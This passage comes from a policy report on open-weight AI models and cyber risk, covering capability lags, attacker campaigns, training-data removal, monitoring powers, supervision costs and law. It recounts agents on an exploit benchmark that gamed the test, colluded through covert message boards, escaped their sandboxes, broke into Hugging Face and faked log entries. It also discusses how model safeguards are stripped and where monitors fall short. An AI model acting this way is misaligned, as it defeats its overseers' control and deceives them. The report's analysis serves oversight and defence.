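| AISI, short tasks, July | GLM-5.2 (June) | Claude Opus 4.6 (February) | 4 months |
| AISI, simulated company network, July | GLM-5.2 (June) | Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | Nearly 7 months |
| Barry, index of several tests, October | GLM-5.3 (August) | Between GPT-5.4 (March) and GPT-5.5 (April) | 6–7 months |
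| AISI, three new simulated networks, December | Kimi K3.1 Pro (weights in November) | Claude Mythos 5 (June) | About 5 months |

Epoch counts the lag back from the month of its analysis, while AISI counts the time between the two models' releases. GLM-5.3 was only four or five months behind by AISI's method. AISI measured lags of six to ten months through most of 2025, so the gap narrowed and has since stayed about the same.

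Good results on such tests don't mean that a model could break into a well-defended company. AISI's July network had no staff trying to stop the attack and no penalty for setting off alarms. The security firm Irregular tested GLM-5.3 on 13 multi-stage attacks, and the model completed three at least once, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). AISI's December networks had stronger defences, and neither Kimi K3.1 Pro nor Mythos 5 completed the hardest one.

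The lag gives defenders time to use a strong model before most attackers have anything comparable. In April 2026, Anthropic began offering Mythos Preview to selected defenders through a programme called Project Glasswing. Fasano and colleagues report that these defenders found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software. GLM-5.3 came out four months later.

Finding a flaw doesn't protect users until they install the fix. If an organisation takes nine months to install one, a six-month lag leaves it exposed for three. Published fixes also help attackers, since GLM-5.3 worked from them. Ament and colleagues recommend keeping fixes private until they are ready to ship, and shipping them sooner. Firefox and Chrome already update every week, but that may still be too slow when an exploit takes less than two days.

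### What attackers have done with open-weight agents

Unit 42, the research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, described the clearest case in July 2026. A Chinese-speaking operator connected a DeepSeek model to Hermes Agent, an open-source agent program, and directed it through Telegram. The agent chose targets, looked for published exploits and started attacks without further instructions.

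*Threat Actor Uses DeepSeek to Launch Autonomous Cyberattack Campaign* (IANS, 2026) reports that the campaign covered 460 targets and obtained login cookies from three systems. *Chinese Hacker Uses DeepSeek AI to Orchestrate Vulnerability Exploits* (Poireault, 2026) lists three flaws that the agent tried and failed to exploit by itself. The operator stole the data in an attack run by hand. The operator didn't gain full control of any target.

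Low prices help most when few attempts succeed, as with the three in 460 here. If each target had taken as much computing as one of AISI's test tasks, the tokens would have cost about $130 on DeepSeek V4 Pro and $5,750 on Claude Opus 4.5. An operator might well pay $130 in the hope of getting three sets of cookies, but not $5,750. DeepSeek also sells access to its models, so the operator needn't have run the weights privately.

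Some attackers may pay nothing for computing. Google suspects a group with links to China, which it calls UNC6508, of breaking into other organisations' cloud systems and running an open-weight model there. The Hacker News' *Autonomous AI Agents Compromise Thousands of Credentials in Under Six Hours* (2026) notes that this also keeps the group's activity hidden from AI companies.

Other reports are less conclusive. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that the security company Dream found attackers had used open-source agents against Taiwan's government. "Open-source" may describe only the agent program, so the model may not have been open-weight. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reports that members of Russian-language forums have discussed how easily they can get round GLM-5.2's restrictions. These discussions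 show interest but don't show that any attacks took place.

### Cases with proprietary models

Attackers can use closed models for large attacks. In autumn 2025, Anthropic reported the first large-scale espionage campaign carried out almost entirely by AI, as Booz Allen Hamilton's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) recounts. The attackers used Claude. In a later analysis of people who had misused its models for hacking, Anthropic rated 33% as medium or high risk in the first half of the period it studied and 56% in the second half. Google has found a Chinese-aligned espionage group using its Gemini models.

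In the case behind the headline in The Hacker News, a criminal group's agents compromised thousands of credentials in under six hours. Google didn't say which model the agents used, so the case can't count as evidence about either open-weight or closed models.

Comparing the number of misuse cases involving proprietary models with the number involving models that attackers run themselves would be misleading. Makers of proprietary models can monitor how customers use them and publish what they find, but nobody can monitor self-run models in the same way.

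Evidence of wider harm is also hard to interpret. In early October, Nathan Lambert argued that little had changed in the month or more since GLM-5.3's weights came out, and that even an open release of Mythos in April would have sped up existing trends rather than caused a disaster. A wave of critical vulnerability disclosures, called "Black October", followed later that month. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) largely stands by his view but admits to being nervous. A rise in disclosures may partly be good news, since defenders with better tools would also find more flaws.

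### Removing hacking data before release

Moonshot tried to make Kimi K3.1 Pro less useful to attackers by removing material about cyberattacks from its training. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, gives the results of the company's own test of exploiting real software flaws:

| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% |
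| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the cuts | 90.5% |

Removing the data doubled the model's failure rate, from 9.5% to 19%, but erased only a sixth of its improvement over K3. An attacker who could retry failures would need about 12% more attempts per success, a small increase compared with the price differences between models. AISI's December result also came from the released version, so the model matched Mythos 5 even without the data.

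The effect may be small partly because hacking draws on general programming skill, which Moonshot AI was trying to improve. Moonshot says K3.1 Pro is K3 with further training, so it also started with whatever knowledge K3 already had.

Removing training data should have a more lasting effect than training a model to refuse. AISI warns that people who have the weights can often undo refusal training easily, because the model still has the knowledge. After data removal, they would have to find suitable material and train the model on it. That would be expensive for a model of nearly three trillion parameters, but a single well-funded group could do it and share the new weights. An agent with web access can also look up some of what the model never learned, much as the DeepSeek agent searched for published exploits. Moonshot's figures describe the model on release, and nobody yet knows how much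 further training it would take to restore the missing ability.

### Cheap labour for defenders

Defenders can buy the same work at the same price. At the rate of the six releases in Epoch's study, Mozilla would put out about 55 releases a year. It could have an agent attack each one for $1,000, or about $55,000 a year. According to Axios, Zhipu says its GLM models have found more than 2,400 security flaws, over 1,000 of them critical or high in severity.

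Open-weight models can help defenders when proprietary models refuse. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a security test that went wrong. Hugging Face tried to use leading American models to analyse data from the attack, but they refused because they couldn't distinguish a defender from an attacker. It used the open-weight model GLM-5.2 instead, according to *Chinese open-source model helps US system rein in rogue agent* (Chen, Tao and Chen, 2026), which cites Reuters. That article appeared in China's state-run Global Times, but *China’s Zhipu AI model contains hack after OpenAI models go rogue* (Shen, 2026) also describes the use of GLM-5.2.

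Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that a system that stops one attack can stop millions more. Papadatos, of SaferAI, considers this overstated. He points out in The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* that a ransomware gang can change its methods in a week, but a hospital can't.

The cost of checking supports Papadatos on this point. An attacker can ignore a hundred failed attempts, but a software maker has to investigate every reported flaw and check that each fix doesn't break anything, so cheaper tokens reduce its costs by a smaller percentage than the attacker's. But one good fix protects everyone who installs it, and defenders can often use the strongest models months before attackers have an equivalent. Epoch takes no position on which side gains more overall.

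Small organisations may end up worse off even if defenders as a whole benefit. In the invented example, a clinic worth $10,000 to a thief was too small for the skilled criminal but is well above the agent's $6,000 threshold. Such a clinic may have no security staff, so software that updates itself would probably protect it better than an agent whose warnings nobody has time to read.

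## Who can monitor or stop an agent that runs on open weights?

A company that hosts an open-weight model can monitor its customers' agents and cut them off, much as the maker of a proprietary model can. If the deployer runs the model privately, nobody else sees all of the agent's work, and outsiders can act only through the machines the deployer rents, the websites the agent visits or the law. But even a supplier with full control may not notice what its agents are doing. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, and OpenAI didn't realise until a week after Hugging Face had shut them out.

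Human supervision also costs about the same whichever model does the work. Having people read 1% of what 100 continuous agents write would cost about $38,000 a month, nearly three times as much as running the agents on MiniMax M3.

### What each party can see and stop

| | Proprietary model | Open-weight model on a host | Self-hosted open-weight model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model maker | Sees prompts and replies; can close an account or withdraw the model | Sees nothing unless it is also the host | Sees nothing; can't withdraw the weights |
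| Third-party host | If licensed, has much the same view as the maker | Sees prompts, replies and payments; can close an account | Not involved |
| Cloud or hardware supplier | Deals with the maker, not the deployer | Deals with the host, not the deployer | Can end the rental of a machine; has no control over one it has sold |
| Deployer | Sees the agent's actions, often with only a summary of its reasoning; can stop it | Sees the actions and usually the reasoning; can stop it | Sees everything the model writes; can stop it |
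| Websites and payment services | See the requests that reach them; can refuse | Same | Same |
| State | Can give orders to the maker | Can give orders to hosts in its territory | Can act against landlords, chip sellers and any deployer it can find |

The maker of a proprietary model can switch it off for everyone. On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to give any foreign person access to Claude Mythos 5 or Fable 5. Anthropic couldn't check every user's nationality in real time, so it disabled both models worldwide (Khawam, 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*).

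Model makers also have finer controls, such as banning individual accounts. In October, Anthropic said it had banned tens of thousands of accounts for distillation (training one model on another's answers). It reported that its detector wrongly flagged fewer than 0.1% of cases (Zhou, 2026, *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*).

The maker of an open-weight model can't monitor or stop copies it doesn't run itself. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) points out that a maker can't recall released weights. A joint report by the House Homeland Security Committee and the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party (2026) puts the cost of stripping the safeguards from Zhipu's newest model at a few thousand dollars of computing.

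When a third party hosts the model, it takes over some of the maker's powers. The accounts and bills it uses to get paid also provide oversight. An account links the agent to a customer, and a bill shows when the agent was active and how much it read, even if the host deletes the text. A spending limit can stop a runaway agent while everyone is asleep. The agents made 47 requests in the measured hour, or about 34,000 a month at that rate. A host would almost certainly notice a customer running 1,000 times as many agents, because they would send 34 million requests a month.

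Much open-weight use still passes through such accounts. Gillin reports that open-weight models' share of the tokens handled by Vercel, which routes requests to many models, rose from 7% in December 2025 to 56% in August 2026. Eight of the ten most used models on OpenRouter that month were open-weight, according to Mozilla. These figures cover only traffic through intermediaries, so they don't measure how much work runs on private machines.

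A company that hosts an open-weight model has less power over a customer than the maker of a proprietary model does, because the customer can run the same model elsewhere. The host may also know less about customers who come through a marketplace, because it may deal only with the marketplace's account. A host that competes on price has little reason to pay for close monitoring.

A cloud company that rents out whole machines knows who is paying, how many chips they use and how much data they send over the network, but it normally doesn't read what the model writes. A chip seller may not even know where its chips end up. *The China syndrome threatens America's AI lead even with chip controls* (2026) estimates that Chinese companies and the Chinese military now have $10 billion worth of restricted Nvidia chips. In November, the Commerce Department issued an interim rule to close a loophole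 in its chip controls (Dille, 2026, *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole*).

Websites and payment services can see and refuse the same activity whether or not an agent runs on open weights. Site owners used to rely on a file that asks automated visitors to stay away, and on signs of automation such as impossibly fast clicking. Newer agents can work in the user's own browser, with the user's login, and imitate human mouse movements, according to Pattison and colleagues. Sites have responded with harder tests for visitors and lawsuits over computer fraud or breach of their terms. In 2000, a US court stopped a program that generated about 1.5% of eBay's traffic, treating it as trespass.

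A government can give orders to any of these companies in its territory. The June directive took effect abruptly because one company controlled access to the two models. To stop an open-weight model, a government would have to reach every host and then find the private copies. Large models are easier to find because few individuals own the hardware to run them. GLM-5.2, for example, needs four data-centre chips. A model that fits on a desktop machine may leave traces only in the systems its agents access.

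### When OpenAI lost track of its own agents

OpenAI had every power in the first column of the table when its agents attacked Hugging Face. It held the weights, ran the servers and kept the logs.

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test in which they have to attack software and retrieve a hidden code as proof. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure its models' full capabilities, and it kept the agents in isolated environments called sandboxes. Many of the tasks may have been impossible. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, 198 of the 898 had never been solved by any model.

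Agents stuck on these tasks began looking for ways to cheat. They found they could leave messages for one another in Artifactory, a store of software packages that the sandboxes shared. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) estimates that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files there, and that about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. The attack seemed to be aimed more at learning how the test's scoring program worked than at stealing the answers.

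OpenAI missed several chances to stop this:

- **26 May:** By this date, an internal team had seen an agent using an earlier message board and getting forbidden internet access.
- **27 June:** A security alert led staff to an ExploitGym run that was using Artifactory as a message board. The staff on call advised that they didn't need to stop it.
- **5 July:** After Artifactory crashed, staff found that agents had gained administrator control of it. They took it offline and blocked the weaknesses they knew about.
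- **7 July:** OpenAI restarted the tests. The leaders responsible for incidents didn't yet understand the significance of the message board.
- **8 July:** Agents built a new message board and reached the internet.
- **11–13 July:** Agents broke into Hugging Face's systems.
- **19–20 July:** Another alert led OpenAI to investigate, and a day later it connected its agents to the break-in.

Hugging Face itself detected the attack. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes a system that uses language models to separate real threats from routine security alerts. The company shut the agents out two days after they broke in, according to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, and announced the intrusion on 16 July without knowing who was behind it.

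OpenAI argues that the safeguards on its commercial products would have caught the attack. In early experiments after the incident, its standard instructions and agent program made models more than 100 times less likely to attack systems outside their task. A second model that reviews risky actions would have flagged most of the dangerous ones. OpenAI ran these tests itself, already knowing what to look for. If the results are right, much of the protection comes from the program around the model. Whoever deploys an open-weight agent can add similar instructions and a reviewing model, or leave them out.

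OpenAI's control of the weights helped most after it discovered the problem. By 23 July, it had shut down all work on the family of models mainly responsible, and it then moved the weights to restricted storage. If the weights had been public, OpenAI could have stopped its own agents but not copies run by others.

Switching off a model doesn't undo what its agents have done. OpenAI's staff had to remove 22 administrator accounts that the agents had created and disable 311 of their message stores. On 19 July, agents running on a different model had regained administrator access using keys and code that the earlier agents left behind.

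The incident is also a warning for anyone who leaves agents running for a long time, because OpenAI found that agents were more likely to use the message board the longer they were allowed to work. An always-on agent that has an impossible task and no limit on its effort has plenty of time to look for a way around the rules.

### What self-hosting lets people inspect

A deployer who runs the model can record all of its prompts, replies and written reasoning. Proprietary suppliers often withhold some of this. Zhou reports that Anthropic says its measures against distillation cut the reasoning outsiders can extract by 90% to 99%. These measures protect the company's work from competitors, but they may also leave an honest deployer with less to check.

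Logs are useful only if the agent can't alter them. METR found false entries in about 7% of the OpenAI transcripts it evaluated, because agents had learned to make one command look like another. All the cases it saw were small. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed changed the logs its graders and monitors used. A deployer can reduce the risk by recording the agent's actions from a separate machine that the agent can't write to.

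Self-hosting also keeps the model the same, so after an accident the deployer can run the same weights on the same prompts and see how often the fault recurs. A proprietary supplier may have changed or withdrawn the model by then, and a third-party host may have changed its software or the precision of the weights. But a self-hosted model keeps its faults until the deployer replaces it, because the maker can't correct private copies.

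Outside researchers benefit as well. For the OpenAI investigation, two METR employees and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days on OpenAI's premises over three visits. OpenAI could remove any non-public information, and it limited them to thirty direct quotations from the models' reasoning. METR thought OpenAI was forthcoming and that the redactions removed nothing important to its conclusions.

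METR wants future investigators to be able to run the models themselves, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data, according to The Decoder. Anyone with enough hardware can run an open-weight model without asking permission, but the other three still depend on the maker or the deployer. Open weights therefore make it easier to study what a model tends to do, but not necessarily to find out what a particular agent did on a private server.

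In Hugging Face's own investigation, an open-weight model went through more than 17,000 recorded actions in hours, which the company says would normally take days. Because the model ran on the company's own machines, none of the stolen passwords in the logs had to leave its network.

Deployers can use all of this to supervise their agents, but it is little evidence of how many will. Someone who wants to hide an agent's work can choose not to keep logs.

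### What it costs to supervise 100 agents

In the measured hour, the agents wrote about 30,000 tokens, or 22,500 words. If 100 agents each wrote at that rate around the clock, they would produce 54 million words a day, which would take a person 3,600 hours to read at 250 words a minute.

Reading a random 1% would take 36 hours a day, the work of about seven full-time people. At the $35 an hour assumed in the Pegatron study, that would cost $38,300 a month. The table compares this with the cost of tokens at the hourly rates used earlier, for prompts that average 80,000 tokens.

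| 100 agents for a month | MiniMax M3 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Claude Fable 5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens | $13,900 | $98,600 | $259,000 |
| People reading 1% of the output | $38,300 | $38,300 | $38,300 |
| Reading as a share of the total | 73% | 28% | 13% |

Supervision takes up more of the budget as the price of the model falls, because cheaper tokens don't make people read faster. If cheap tokens lead a deployer to run ten times as many agents, the cost of having people read the same share of the output rises tenfold.

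A 1% sample is also unlikely to catch a rare event. The chance that it includes at least one of n harmful actions is:

**1 − 0.99ⁿ**

A single harmful action has a 1% chance of appearing in the sample, so there must be 299 harmful actions for a 95% chance that at least one appears. If 700 attacking agents each take one harmful action, that chance is 99.9%. Sampling is therefore good at finding a habit that many agents share, but it is unlikely to stop the first agent that does something terrible. Whoever reads the sample also has to recognise the problem and act on it, which OpenAI's staff didn't do in June.

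Having another model do the reading is much cheaper. At the July price, MiniMax M3 could read everything the 100 agents wrote, plus all the new text they received, for about $4,200 a month. That cost falls with token prices, but people still have to investigate the alerts. The agents would make about 113,000 requests a day, so a monitor that wrongly flagged 0.1% of them would raise 113 false alarms a day. At ten minutes each, checking them would cost $20,000 a month in staff time, more than the agents' own tokens would cost on M3.

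A model may also miss things. METR had about 1,300 extremely long transcripts and had to leave much of the analysis to what it calls "often-unreliable AI agents". It used roughly $400,000 worth of computing on the investigation, including its experiments.

The deployers described earlier supervise their agents in very different ways. Stripe's engineers review every change, while Zhang left his research agents without new directions for days at a time. OpenAI recommends that Codex users let a second model check any action that needs special permission, and that model can block the action or ask the user. Since the July attack, Hugging Face has had a system that calls a member of staff within minutes of a serious alert, on any day of the week. Most of these examples come from companies with specialist staff, and a private user with five agents probably has nothing similar.

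### The law in December 2026

The European Union's AI Act applies to makers of general-purpose models sold or released in the EU, wherever the maker is based. Since August 2025, they have had to document their models, publish a summary of the training data and adopt a policy for respecting copyright. The European Commission gained the power to fine them in August 2026.

A maker that releases a model under a free and open-source licence doesn't have to provide most of the documentation, but it still needs the summary and the copyright policy. The Commission interprets "open-source" narrowly, so a licence that restricts large users may not qualify. Kimi K3's licence probably doesn't, because it has a special rule for large hosts.

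The exemption disappears for a model with "systemic risk". The Act presumes such a risk if training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The maker then has to test the model, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. A common estimate of the computation is:

**training operations ≈ 6 × parameters used per token × training tokens**

GLM-5.2 uses about 40 billion parameters for each token, so it would cross the threshold after about 42 trillion training tokens, a plausible amount for a recent large model. A mixture-of-experts design makes a model more likely to stay below the threshold, but the Commission can still designate a model below it as risky.

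The Act also has rules for deployers, mainly those who use AI for high-risk purposes such as choosing whom to hire. They must keep the system's logs for at least six months and assign people to oversee it, whether or not the weights are open. An agent that fixes software bugs would normally fall outside these rules. The rules were originally due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them, to December 2027 at the latest for uses such as hiring.

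Among US states, California has the most relevant laws. Its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act took effect in January 2026 and covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold. Makers of these models must report critical safety incidents, and those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish their safety plans. Open-weight models are not exempt, but many are probably too small to be covered. New York has passed a similar law, due to take effect in January 2027.

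Another California law, in effect since January 2026, applies to agents of any size. Under it, a company or person who developed, modified or used an AI system cannot avoid liability by arguing that the system acted autonomously. A plaintiff must still prove the rest of the case, including the defendant's fault where the law requires it.

### How Washington decided against a ban

The release of Kimi K3 in July 2026 led the Trump administration to consider much stronger measures. The options included sanctions, a trade blacklist and a ban on American cloud companies doing business with Chinese makers of open-weight models, according to The Decoder's *Silicon Valley's rift over open source pushes back contemplated White House bans*, which cites the New York Times. OpenAI and Anthropic pushed for restrictions on Chinese rivals, while executives at Nvidia, Microsoft, Google and Meta argued against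 them. David Sacks, an outside adviser to the White House, accused the leading closed labs of wanting the government to "eliminate their open-source competition", according to Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026).

The administration backed off and turned to making American models more competitive. It defended open weights in general but accused Moonshot of secretly distilling Anthropic's Fable. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said sanctions remained possible for distillation that amounts to theft, according to Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026).

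In August, the White House settled on a voluntary system that lets companies submit closed models for government review before release. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) reports that the framework explicitly rules out any reading that would restrict open models after release.

Congress has concentrated on what the government uses. A House bill introduced on 1 October would bar federal agencies from using Chinese models or software built on them. A section of the Senate's defence bill would do the same for the Defense Department and also cover models derived from Chinese ones. Neither had become law by mid-October, according to Zhou, who thinks such rules could still discourage government contractors from using Chinese models elsewhere. The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026) describes another bill, which would promote American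 open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones.

Rules about derived models would be hard to enforce because anyone can adapt a model, rename it and put it inside another product without disclosing where it came from. The House committees found that companies across the economy use Chinese open-weight models and that much of this use is hard to track.

Blacklisting a company may not stop people from using its models. Zhipu is on the Commerce Department's Entity List, which restricts trade with listed companies, but Hugging Face still used Zhipu's GLM-5.2 to investigate the July attack. Tom's Hardware noted that downloadable weights could make an outright ban nearly impossible to enforce.

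The debate continued in December, when the Business Software Alliance, a trade group, urged lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight models (Dille, 2026, *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models*). China could also reduce the supply, since Beijing was apparently considering export limits in July on Chinese AI, including open-weight models (Uren, 2026, *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models*). Such limits would affect future releases but not the copies people already have.

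### Proposals short of a ban

Governments could put duties on hosts and cloud companies, which already manage customer accounts and can cut off service. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) argues that policymakers worried about misuse should focus more on the firms that provide access. In 2025, the Trump administration considered letting American companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed the models' security and accepted liability for any breach, according to Axios.

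No host could honestly give that guarantee for a model whose training data it has never seen, so such a rule might amount to a ban. The few companies large enough to take the risk would also face less competition and could charge more. A lighter duty to identify customers and investigate complaints would avoid most of these problems. But the customers who most need watching could still move to a foreign host or their own machines, and honest users would pay for the checks.

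An earlier article in Just Security objects more strongly to customer checks as part of export controls, saying such checks would destroy open access and do little about domestic misuse. That is a good argument against requiring everyone who downloads a model to register, but a weaker one against checks by hosts, which already know who pays them.

Pattison and colleagues want agents to identify themselves and the people they work for. In return, websites would disclose how they treat agents and restrict them only as needed to prevent specific harms. This would help a shop distinguish a customer's assistant from a program copying its whole catalogue. But a criminal's agent can lie or pretend to be a person, so honest agents would be the easiest for a website to block. Identification would work better for payments, where a bank can refuse any agent whose account holder it doesn't know.

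Holding deployers liable would give them a reason to pay for supervision, whichever model they use, and would leave the choice of method to the people who know what the agent is doing. But it can be hard to find the deployer and collect damages. Hugging Face didn't know whose agents had attacked it until OpenAI got in touch. If the attacker had been an anonymous person with rented chips, Hugging Face might have had nobody to sue. And someone who spends $139 a month to run an agent on MiniMax M3 may be unable to pay for $1 million in damage. Compulsory insurance could cover some of that, but only if the deployer obeys the law and buys it.

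Just Security's *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models* proposes requiring every model, open or closed, to pass tests for cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of human control before it can enter the American market, with further tests afterwards. Tech Policy Press also opposes a ban but argues that makers of open-weight models should have the same duty to reduce risks as other model makers.

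A foreign developer can ignore an American test and publish the weights. Even a model that passes may become dangerous when someone removes its safeguards, so testers would have to examine modified versions too. If they later find a serious problem, no one can recall the copies. A government could still order hosts in its territory to stop serving a model that fails. Most small firms without a suitable server of their own would then be unable to use it.
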